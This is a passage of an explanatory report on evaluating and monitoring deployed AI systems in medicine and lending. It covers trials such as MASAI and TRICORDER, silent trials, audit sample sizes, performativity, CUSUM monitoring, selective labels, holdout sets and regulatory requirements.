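The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (P = 0.031), unlike the difference in interval cancers. But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or in the interval, so the AI influences both numbers.

The AI arm had 65 more cancers in total. Random assignment should have given the arms about the same number of women with cancer, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The AI can't have caused the cancers, so most of the extra ones probably have undiagnosed counterparts in the control arm. If we leave out 65 of the cancers found at screening with AI, sensitivity in the AI arm becomes 273/355, or 77%. That is only 3 points higher than in the control arm, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial therefore provides good evidence that AI-supported reading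 finds more cancers, but only weak evidence that it finds more of the cancers that would have caused symptoms within two years.

The extra cancers could still be worth finding, because some would have grown and turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily (overdiagnosis). Lång and colleagues raised this concern at the interim analysis, when the AI arm had 60 in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue, and the control arm had 38. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is more optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, but a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to matter in an elderly woman's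 lifetime.

Later screening rounds could help show whether the extra cancers found with AI were harmless. If the control arm's total caught up, the AI had found those cancers early, and if the gap remained, some of them were probably harmless. But this works only if the control arm stays on standard screening. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported reading. If AI finds the same sort of harmless cancers in the control arm, the totals will converge anyway.

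We also don't know whether AI-supported reading saves lives. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three published analyses had overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". It is a sensible substitute, but the trial couldn't show a clear difference in that rate.

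The radiologists also knew which arm they were reading and may have taken more care because of it. The results cover one screening round, with one AI program and one make of mammography machine.

### A second doctor and a laboratory for every patient

MASAI compared two groups of women. In a Nigerian study, every patient provided both sides of the comparison. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language model that gives health workers a second opinion, at two private clinics in the city of Kano. The health workers had a three-year diploma and less training than a doctor. The study took 660 patients through the same steps:

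1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan, covering the diagnosis, tests and treatment.
2. The language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient without seeing either plan, and decided on the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. (For the last two, only certain age groups qualified, and only women and girls for urinary infections.)
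5. The doctor, now with the test results, rated both plans without being told which was which.

The AI's advice never reached the patient, so it couldn't change the outcome or decide who had a test.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after seeing the advice, and said in 95% of cases that it had helped them to provide better care. The doctors, however, found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revision lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2). The share of plans that omitted a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%. Tests that the doctors considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

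The laboratory results allow a comparison that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion:

| | Patients who had it | Of these, test planned before advice | Of these, test planned after advice | Others, test planned before advice | Others, test planned after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 300 | 278 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 25 | 38 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 37 | 60 |

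The health workers planned a test for 19 of the 79 cases before the AI's advice and for 20 after it. In an ordinary clinic that relied on their plans, the other 59 or 60 would have had no test and left no record, and an evaluator could have concluded that the health workers rarely missed anything. The one malaria case that dropped out was a health worker's mistake, since the AI had advised confirming a positive malaria test before starting treatment.

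Abaluck and colleagues also had academic doctors review the written notes for 59 patients. These doctors thought the advice had reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The clinic doctors who had met the same patients saw a fall of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. One possible reason for the gap is that the advice improved the notes more than the care they described. A reviewer who sees only the notes can't tell whether the health worker overlooked a symptom. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the paperwork also got better ratings, but there was no clear difference in treatment failures.

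The academic doctors could also have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, and more highly trained doctors may give more weight to its long-term dangers. The 59 patients weren't typical, since the researchers picked cases where the clinic doctor had judged the original plan very harmful or the two plans very different.

The study has other limits. The health workers knew that researchers were watching and that their plans wouldn't affect anybody, so they may have behaved differently from usual. No group revised its plans without AI advice, so some of the changes may have come from a second look. When the clinic doctors guessed which plan was the revised one, they were right 58% of the time. They tended to prefer the plan they thought had AI help, though adjusting for this hardly changed the results. Some patients refused the tests or missed them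 for other reasons, which left 85 malaria results unknown. Because the doctors treated everyone, the study can't show whether patients would have recovered faster under the revised plans.

### Silent running before launch

A cheaper option is to run the AI on real cases as they arrive but hide its output from the staff. Developers call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model had an AUC of 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial. Because the staff did not see its output, the faulty version did not affect any child's treatment. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further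 silent data sets.

In silent running, doctors don't see the AI's predictions, so the AI can't influence the data used to evaluate it. If it predicts a heart attack, for example, its warning can't prevent the heart attack. But doctors still choose whom to test, and their choices can distort the results.

Suppose the hospital with 10,000 scans had run its AI silently. Of the 500 ill people, its doctors test 300, mostly those with obvious signs of disease, and the AI flags 285 of them. It flags only 115 of the other 200, whose disease is harder to see. The AI's true sensitivity is 400/500, or 80%, but the hospital would estimate it at 285/300, or 95%, from the silent trial. To correct this, the hospital would have to test some of the people its doctors didn't select.

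A silent trial also can't show what staff will do with the AI's output. *High Time for Pathology AI* says that such a trial can test accuracy and technical reliability on incoming cases, but can't directly establish that the AI reduces pathologists' workload. Measuring the effect on workload directly requires putting the AI into use.

Hiding the output raises an ethical problem if the AI works. In a shadow-mode evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see what an AI had found on chest X-rays. This is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the AI works, but harder once there is good evidence that it finds cancers early, so a silent trial should have an end date. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes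 that silent trials lack formal guidance, and the researchers quoted in University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* want them to become mandatory.

### How many unflagged cases to audit

After launch, random audits can reveal cases the AI misses. They remove the bias from checking only flagged cases, but a small audit can easily find no missed cases even when the AI misses many.

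Let p be the share of unflagged cases that are misses. The chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean audit, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If n random audits find no misses, we can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

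The hospital's AI did not flag 9,000 people. If 300 random audits of them are all clean, the miss rate could still be 3/300, or 1%, which is 90 missed patients. The AI flagged 400 ill people, so its sensitivity would then be only 82%.

| Random audits, all clean | Miss rate could be as high as | Missed patients among 9,000 | Sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 270 | 60% |
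| 300 | 1% | 90 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 | 94% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 98% |

(The rule is a little too cautious in the last row, because the audits cover a third of all the unflagged people.)

The upper limit on the miss rate hardly depends on how many cases the AI handles, but the upper limit on the number of misses grows with the number of unflagged cases. For a system that leaves 9 million cases unflagged, the same 300 clean audits would put that limit at 90,000 misses.

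If the audit finds misses, the limit rises to about 4.7/n for one miss and 6.3/n for two. One miss in 300 audited cases would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 1.6%, or about 140 patients. An evaluator who finds a miss should not draw a new sample and report only the new sample, because almost any system will have a clean audit with enough attempts.

The rule also assumes that every audit produces a correct answer. If the hospital's test detects only 80% of cases, the limit becomes 3/(0.8 × n), or 1.25% for 300 audits. People who don't turn up are a bigger problem. If 270 of the 300 come and all are healthy, but the other 30 are all ill, the sample's true miss rate is 10%.

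Random samples can also contain too few failures for other purposes, such as measuring what share of defects an automatic grader catches. In an example of Jarmak's, 1,000 outputs include 20 defects, so a random sample of 100 will contain about two. With only two defects, each one changes the measured share by 50 percentage points. Auditing more of the suspicious cases helps, as long as the evaluator then weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

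An audit measures how often the AI is wrong, but it can't show whether people do better because of the AI. Showing that requires a comparison group without the AI.

### Randomising whole sites or periods

Randomising individual cases can fail if the AI also affects the control arm, as when doctors apply what they learned from its advice to control patients. Randomising whole clinics largely avoids this problem.

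The British TRICORDER trial obtained outcomes independently of the AI it tested, a stethoscope that looks for signs of heart failure, irregular heartbeat and valve disease. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection* gives the results. The researchers randomly assigned 96 general practices to have the stethoscope and 109 to continue as usual. According to the trial's published plan, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, clinicians could choose which patients to use it on, and outcomes came from patients' ordinary care records. The comparison could therefore include all 1.55 million registered patients, even though hardly any were examined with the device.

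Practices with the stethoscope didn't detect more heart failure than practices without it (detection rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Yet Eko Health, which makes the stethoscope, announced that detection of heart failure was 2.3 times as high among patients who had the AI examination. This is an as-treated comparison. Doctors presumably used the stethoscope mainly on patients they were already worried about, who are more likely to have heart failure. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, contrasted the early press reports with the intention-to-treat result.

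The stethoscope may still be useful despite this result. Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, so fewer than 2% of patients had one. If the device doubled detection in 2% of patients, and those patients had an average risk, detection in the whole practice would rise by only 2%, which is within the confidence interval. NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* quotes one of the trial's leaders as saying that some practices used the stethoscope less over time because it added steps to their work.

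The trial's other main outcome resembles MASAI's interval cancers. A stethoscope that prompts more tests can increase the number of diagnoses, so the trial also compared how often patients were diagnosed through a hospital admission rather than in the community. A patient admitted to hospital with heart failure may be one the practice could have diagnosed earlier.

Randomising sites rather than patients leaves fewer units to randomise, so the arms can differ by chance. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* gives 1,342 new cases of heart failure in the AI arm and 1,984 in the other. The rate per registered patient in the AI arm was 0.82 times the rate in the other arm, so the published ratio of 0.94 presumably allows for differences between the practices.

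Patients at the same site also tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. If sites have m patients each, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between sites. With 20 clinics of 500 patients and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is 6. The 10,000 patients then provide about as much information as 1,670 whom researchers had randomised individually.

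A company with a single site can randomise periods instead. The support desk could toss a coin each morning to decide whether the AI is on that day. This is better than comparing the month before launch with the month after, because a new product or a holiday might change the requests between those months. Effects can still carry over from one day to the next. If the AI gives a wrong answer on Monday and the customer comes back on Tuesday, when the AI is off, the staff get a difficult request that the AI caused. The company can reduce this error by assigning every follow-up to the day of the customer's first request. It can also use longer periods and exclude the start of each from the analysis, as long as it decides how much to exclude before seeing any results.

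In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the AI and switches to it on a randomly chosen date. Sánchez mentions one at four stroke centres. The design suits an organisation that intends to give everybody the AI eventually. But the periods with the AI come later on average, so if care is improving anyway, a simple comparison will overstate the AI's benefit. The analysis has to compare sites that have switched with sites that haven't yet, and four sites allow few such comparisons.

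### A protocol

Once an evaluator has decided which effect to estimate, these steps protect the result, in this order. The support desk serves as the example.

1. Register every case before the AI acts on it. The desk's software gives each request a number when it arrives, then assigns it to an arm, and only then shows it to the AI. If the AI crashes or hands over, the request is still on the list. MASAI's computer assigned mammograms before the AI had analysed them, so a failure to produce a score couldn't remove anyone.

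2. Fix the source of the outcome. The company might phone every customer after a week and ask whether the problem is solved. The callers shouldn't know which arm the request was in, and they should use the same questions and make the same number of attempts in both arms. The AI's own note that it has closed the case doesn't count.

3. Set the exclusion rules. A rule should use only facts from before assignment, such as the customer's country, or events that have nothing to do with the AI. When something unexpected happens, the evaluator should write down the new rule before looking at results. Abaluck and colleagues discovered that their software had always shown doctors the original plan first. They left all 169 patients from that period out of the doctors' ratings, and registered this decision when they found the error.

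4. Plan the analysis of missing outcomes. If the callers fail to reach 6% of one arm and 5% of the other, the worst-case bounds will be 11 points apart, which is useless for detecting a difference of 2 points. The company should therefore work out beforehand how many customers it can afford to lose, and pay for enough calls to stay below that number. It should also choose its sensitivity analyses now.

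5. Publish the flow of cases, arm by arm. Readers need the number of requests that arrived, entered the experiment, went to each arm, ended in a handover, had a known outcome and entered the analysis, with a reason for every loss. Even simple totals can become confused. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives 105,915 as the number of women whom MASAI randomised, while Sánchez gives 105,934 as the number left after exclusions. Gommers and colleagues' abstract shows that 105,934 is the number randomised, and that 19 exclusions account for the difference. Nineteen women could hardly change MASAI's result, but the Kenyan trial's exclusions were much larger, and readers could judge their effect only because the report gave the numbers.

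## Monitoring a system that keeps changing its own data

A trial like MASAI measures an AI system over one period. Afterwards the patients change, doctors get used to the AI, and its developer releases new versions, so a hospital has to keep checking whether the system still works. But the AI is already influencing what happens to the patients whose outcomes the hospital would use for the check.

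### Success that looks like decay

Suppose an AI monitors 10,000 hospital patients and flags 1,000 as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 300 of the 1,000 would deteriorate, so the AI's precision (the share of its flags that are right) is 30%. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. The hospital's records then show 150 deteriorations among the flagged patients, so the measured precision is 15%.

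The hospital has recorded every outcome (R = 1 throughout), but the AI has changed some of them, which is called performativity. The more effective the treatment, the worse the AI appears to perform. If treatment prevented every deterioration, the recorded precision would be zero. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same pattern for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to the predictions with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure doesn't fall, and the model seems to overestimate risk.

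The hospital can't tell from the 15% whether anything is wrong. The records would be identical if the AI had got worse, so that only 150 of its flagged patients were heading for trouble, and the treatment did nothing. The hospital should replace the AI in that case, but keep it if the AI is still accurate and the treatment is working.

Other measures change too. If 100 of the 9,000 unflagged patients deteriorate, the AI's true sensitivity is 300/400, or 75%, but the recorded figure is 150/250, or 60%. The recorded share of unflagged patients who stay well is still correct, provided the AI affects treatment only through its flags. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated extra treatment in the records of patients whom a published model had flagged. The model's measured AUC fell as the treatment became more common and more effective,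 although its predictions stayed the same.

Performativity can also hide harm, as when a poor prognosis leads doctors to withdraw life support. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models that stay accurate after deployment while making patients worse off, and finds that a drop in a model's ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign of benefit. A hospital that reacts only to falling accuracy could therefore scrap a useful AI and keep a harmful one.

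An intention-to-treat comparison avoids this problem. Suppose the hospital hides the AI's flags for another 10,000 randomly chosen patients, and doctors give none of them the extra treatment. About 400 deteriorate, compared with 250 in the group with the AI, so the AI prevents about 1.5 deteriorations per 100 patients. The comparison uses only outcomes that happened, and it measures the AI's influence on them.

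Precision is different because it depends on what would have happened to flagged patients if nobody had acted on the flags. The hospital can also estimate this from the group without the AI, if the software scores those patients without showing staff the results. In that group, about 300 of the 1,000 patients the software would have flagged will deteriorate. Without such a group, the hospital needs assumptions to estimate precision.

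### Three ways to monitor a readmission model

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) works through the options for monitoring an AI that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. The AI predicts a patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge, and a doctor sees the prediction before deciding whether to book one.

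They considered three things a hospital could monitor:

- Average predictive values. Among patients for whom the AI predicts readmission, the share who would return should stay above a set level, and so should the share of its "no readmission" predictions that are right.
- The same two figures within particular groups of patients.
- Overconfidence. For every kind of patient, the predicted risk should be no more extreme than the true risk, within some tolerance.

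A hospital can monitor each of these with ordinary records, where doctors decide who gets an appointment, or with a lottery that assigns appointments with known probabilities.

| What the hospital monitors | Needed with a lottery | Needed when doctors decide |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Every patient has some chance of each option | The same, plus no unrecorded reasons for doctors' choices that also affect readmission, and a preliminary study of how they choose |
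| Predictive values by group | As above, with groups chosen beforehand | As above, with groups chosen beforehand |
| Overconfidence | No extra assumption | No such unrecorded reasons, but no preliminary study |

The first two targets need inverse probability weighting, since patients with an appointment aren't typical of all patients. As doctors follow the AI more closely, some of those probabilities get closer to zero and the weights get larger. Checking for overconfidence doesn't need weights, because it compares each patient's outcome with the AI's prediction for the option that patient received.

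Feng and colleagues then simulated twelve scenarios in which the risk of readmission suddenly rose after the 500th patient. They set each adjusted method to have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. Among the methods that allowed for performativity, the overconfidence check was consistently the best at detecting the change. Monitoring the recorded predictive values without adjustment was fastest when risk rose for everybody, but only because recorded precision had already dropped when the AI went into use. In some other scenarios it was among the slowest.

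The lottery sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, because it gave appointments to more people than the doctors did. That left fewer patients without an appointment to observe, which slowed detection when the change affected them instead.

Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence with ordinary records is a reasonable choice here. The hospital would then not need to run a lottery, but the simulated doctors used only information in the data to make their decisions, as the method assumes. A real doctor might book an appointment because a patient seems confused or lives alone. An alarm could also mean that the AI was overconfident about some small group from the start, so the hospital might need to recalibrate it before monitoring begins.

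### Adding up the errors

A companion paper, *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024), develops a procedure for AIs that predict only what will happen under standard care. Outcomes for patients who receive extra treatment can't show whether such a prediction was right, so the procedure uses only patients who receive only standard care.

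For each of these patients, the software subtracts the predicted risk from the outcome (1 or 0) and adds the result to a running total, called a cumulative sum or CUSUM. As long as the predictions are right, the positive and negative errors cancel on average. Suppose the AI keeps predicting a 20% risk for patients whose true risk has risen to 30%. Each patient then adds 0.1 on average. After 100 patients the total is about 10, whereas chance would typically move it by 4. After 400 patients it is about 40, whereas chance would typically move it by 8.

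Nobody knows when a change will begin, so the procedure calculates the total from every possible starting point and raises an alarm when the largest total exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the software simulates many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed and allows false alarms in, say, 10% of them. The full version weights the errors by predicted risk, which helps it detect a change confined to high-risk patients. It also estimates the AI's initial accuracy from an early batch of patients.

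The procedure compares outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk because the mix of untreated patients keeps changing. Suppose the AI correctly gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk and another 1,000 a 40% risk:

| | Untreated, 10% risk | Untreated, 40% risk | Deteriorated, all untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat 200 of the high-risk patients | 1,000 | 800 | 420 of 1,800 (23%) |
| Doctors treat 800 of the high-risk patients | 1,000 | 200 | 180 of 1,200 (15%) |

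The overall rate falls by about a third just because doctors have come to trust the AI more. Within each column of patients, the rate is still 10% or 40%. The hospital can also condition on other features that influence doctors, such as age.

This is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is conditional exchangeability, which means that treated patients would have done as well under standard care as untreated patients with the same predicted risk and other included features. This is the "missing at random" condition again, except that here the outcome under standard care is missing because the patient was treated.

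The second assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows doctors to use unrecorded information as long as the resulting error stays the same. Suppose doctors can spot the sickest patients among those with a 40% risk and treat them, so that only 30% of the untreated ones deteriorate. If that figure later rises to 35%, then under this assumption the risk in the whole group has also risen by 5 points. But if doctors come to trust the AI and follow it instead of their own judgment, the 10-point gap may close, which would violate the assumption. The untreated rate would then rise to 40% and could set off an alarm even though the AI was as accurate as before.

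Doctors' trust in the AI can also slow detection. In the main simulations, where the predictions went wrong mostly for high-risk patients, a change took longer to detect when doctors followed the AI more closely. A rival method based on inverse probability weighting never detected the change at the highest level of trust, even though the researchers gave it the true probabilities. If doctors treat everyone above some risk threshold, the CUSUM has no data on the patients with the highest predicted risk, because none of them are left untreated.

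Feng and colleagues also applied the procedure to the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They began monitoring in mid-December 2019, and the procedure raised an alarm in late 2020. The pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs. When the researchers monitored a model that they kept retraining, beginning in October 2020, there was no alarm and the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. An AUC of 0.59 is only a little better than guessing, so a model can pass this kind of monitoring and still be of little use. The study ran the model on past records, so it is a better test of whether the procedure detects change than of whether it copes with doctors who respond to predictions.

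### Estimating the true precision

Both procedures test whether performance has changed. Ansari and colleagues object that neither estimates by how much, and offer formulas that do. For precision,

true precision = recorded precision − (effect of the AI on the outcome rate) / (share of patients flagged).

In the example at the start, the AI lowers the deterioration rate from 4% to 2.5% and flags 10% of patients. This gives 0.15 − (−0.015)/0.10 = 0.30, the correct answer.

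The −0.015 is hard to estimate without a randomised group. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment on those who receive it, and from how many patients received it before and after the AI arrived. Their formulas recovered the true figures in simulations. But if every flagged patient gets a new treatment, any error in its estimated effect carries over in full to the estimated precision. An analyst who thought the treatment lowered the risk by 20 points instead of 15 would get a precision of 35%. Estimating the effect from ordinary records also requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that the hospital has all of that data.

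The two groups also define the counterfactual differently. Feng and colleagues' CUSUM concerns what would happen under standard care alone, while Ansari and colleagues ask what would happen if the hospital didn't have the AI. Suppose doctors would have treated a random third of the 1,000 flagged patients anyway, preventing 50 of the 300 deteriorations. The AI's precision is then 30% by the first definition and 25% by the second. A hospital that compares figures from two monitoring systems should check which definition each uses.

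An evaluator may want to test for performativity before correcting for it. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues proposed adding a small random amount to each of a system's predictions. If the next round of predictions depends on those amounts, the system must be affecting its own inputs, because the amounts could not influence later predictions any other way. This method suits systems that are too entangled with other software to switch off. The researchers, at Stanford and Google, tried it on search engine data to which they had added artificial feedback. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a yes-or-no test of whether predictions change outcomes, which an evaluator can repeat as conditions change.

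### How each version selects the data for the next

Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, general practitioners could already see version 3 scores while version 4 was in development. If doctors help high-scoring patients stay out of hospital, version 4 can learn that such patients are at low risk. It would then give them low scores, their doctors might stop helping, and admissions would rise again.

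Selective labels, where outcomes exist only for cases the system approves, make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* examines a lender that repeatedly retrains its model. Applicants respond to each published model, and the lender approves those who score above a threshold, sees which of them repay, and trains the next model. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, and applicants didn't react too strongly to each new model, repeated retraining would settle on a stable model, one that fits the population it produces. This guarantee fails when the lender sees outcomes only for approved applicants.

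The proof uses a small example. Nine in ten applicants are of type −1 and the rest are of type +1, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. An applicant of type x scores θ × x, the lender approves applicants who score 0 or more, and the predicted chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−θx)).

If the model is trained on everyone's outcomes, the best choice is θ = 0. The model then gives every applicant a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender approves them all. A higher θ would improve predictions for the few type +1 applicants but worsen them for the many type −1 applicants. If the lender instead starts with any θ above 0, it approves only type +1 applicants. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. If that maximum is 3, the model gives type +1 applicants a 95% chance of repaying and type −1 applicants a 5% chance. The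 lender never approves a type −1 applicant, and its records look excellent because every borrower repays.

No applicant in this example reacts to the model, so selection alone causes the damage. The model is also artificially crude because it cannot predict that both types will repay. The example therefore shows how badly retraining can go wrong but is no guide to what usually happens.

The paper's remedy is to train on the actual outcomes of approved applicants and on a pessimistic assumption about refused applicants. For each refused applicant, the lender sets a lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment, and the new model has to do well even if the true chance is at whichever end is worse for it. The ranges can start at 0% to 100% and become narrower if similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. For example, if the chance differs by at most 15 percentage points per unit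 of distance between applicants, an applicant one unit away from borrowers who repay 60% of the time has a chance between 45% and 75%.

If the ranges are valid and the conditions for ordinary retraining to converge hold, the retrained models eventually stay within a fixed distance of the stable model. That distance shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people or narrows the ranges. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the method came closer to the stable model than the other methods tested, including training only on approved applicants. A doubly robust estimator performed very poorly, probably because of the fixed threshold.

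The weak point is the limit of 15 percentage points, which the lender can't learn from approved applicants alone. The main experiments assumed it was known. An additional experiment estimated it from a small number of applicants approved at random, so the remedy may still require some random approvals, though perhaps only a few. A stable model also isn't necessarily a good one, since a different model might make fewer errors on the population it produces.

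Selection can also hide unfairness from one version to the next. One common fairness standard requires a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this share is always 100% among approved applicants. A lender that checks fairness using only those applicants' records will therefore conclude that it treats all groups equally, even if it doesn't.

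### A continuing group without the system

Both problems are easier to handle if the AI never influences some randomly chosen cases. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggested withholding a risk score from some patients in every period and using their outcomes to build the next version. This "holdout set" also works like a clinical trial that continues from version to version. But the patients in it lose whatever benefit the score provides.

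Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large the group should be. If N is the total number of patients and n the number held out, the total cost is

n × k₁ + (N − n) × k₂(n),

where k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score and k₂(n) the average cost with a score built from n patients. A larger group means that more people go without, but everybody else gets a better score.

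The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method puts the best size for the group without the score at 10,271 women, or 2.6%, and another puts it at 13,313. With either size, about 8,170 women in total would develop pre-eclampsia. The paper gives two slightly different risks for women without the score, which imply roughly 17 to 32 more cases in the smaller group than if its members had the score. These numbers are only a guide to the scale because the data used to estimate k₂ were synthetic.

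The best group size grows more slowly than the population. Under a common assumption about how scores improve with more data, it only doubles when the number of patients quadruples. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also recommend erring on the large side, because results can worsen faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

A group meant to measure benefit can be small too. Suppose a chain of hospitals has 100,000 patients a year like those in the first example. Hiding the flags for about 1,340 of them would give an 80% chance of detecting the AI's benefit of 1.5 points, but would lead to about 20 extra deteriorations. The AI would have flagged only about 134 of these patients, so a precision of 30% could be measured only to within about 8 points either way.

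Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reject the idea of avoiding this by building a new score from patients who had a score but no treatment, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated. The CUSUM uses such patients under only one of its two assumptions, and for the easier task of detecting change.

Ansari and colleagues object to withholding an AI that has become part of normal care, because patients without it may be at greater risk or receive less attention. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout set confines the harm from poor predictions to a few people, whereas a score that nobody can update properly gets worse for everyone. They accept that in some settings even one patient without a score would be unacceptable, and think holdout sets suit conditions such as tooth decay better than life-threatening ones.

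The objection to withholding the score is strongest just after a convincing trial. It weakens after several new versions and a change in the patients, because the evidence for the AI is then less reliable. A hospital can limit the harm by withholding the score only for a short time before each update, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose. It could also randomise patients between the old version and the new one, so that every patient still gets a score. That would test whether the update is an improvement, but not whether either version is better than no AI.

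As in any trial that randomises patients, doctors may apply what they have learned from the AI to patients in the holdout set, so those patients may need their own doctors.

Another way to avoid withholding the AI is to reuse an old trial. *Just Trial Once* (2025) tries to use the trial of one version to estimate how patients would have fared with another. One of its assumptions is that, for any given action, a more accurate model never leads to worse outcomes. That would be false if doctors came to trust the more accurate version so much that they stopped catching its remaining mistakes.

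### What regulators ask for

In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA advised that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices should generally have a plan "to help identify and respond to changes in performance" after a device is on the market (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). This advice does not specify how to measure performance when the device alters the outcomes or determines who gets tested. The agency later asked for comments, due by 1 December 2025, on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, according to the lawyers Yoo and Bailey in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's device centre plans to issue a final version of the guidance.

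The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and some lending and hiring systems. The Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing "experience gained from the use of AI systems" to find out whether they need correcting. This definition doesn't mention outcomes that nobody recorded. Under the Act, "serious incidents" include those that indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health. A cancer that an AI missed could meet this definition, but someone would first have to find the cancer and connect it with the AI.

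The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to a Council of the EU document, the proposal dropped a prescribed, harmonised monitoring plan to give companies more flexibility. The European Commission must instead publish guidance on such plans, according to a timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank (FPF, 2026). The Commission could use that guidance to ask companies to state which outcomes their systems leave unrecorded and how they will find those outcomes.

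The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now apply from December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as lending, and from August 2028 for products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. But the Digital Policy Alert database lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable to some of those products since 2 August 2026, so a manufacturer would need legal advice on which date applies.

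Both jurisdictions allow some planned updates. The FDA's final guidance of August 2025 lets a manufacturer get a set of future changes approved in advance and then make them without a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. Under the EU's Act, a change planned for in the original assessment doesn't count as a "substantial modification". The planning stage is a good time for a manufacturer to arrange a holdout set or random audits. But if the plan is only to retrain every few months on whatever outcomes hospitals have recorded, each approved update could repeat the lender's mistake.
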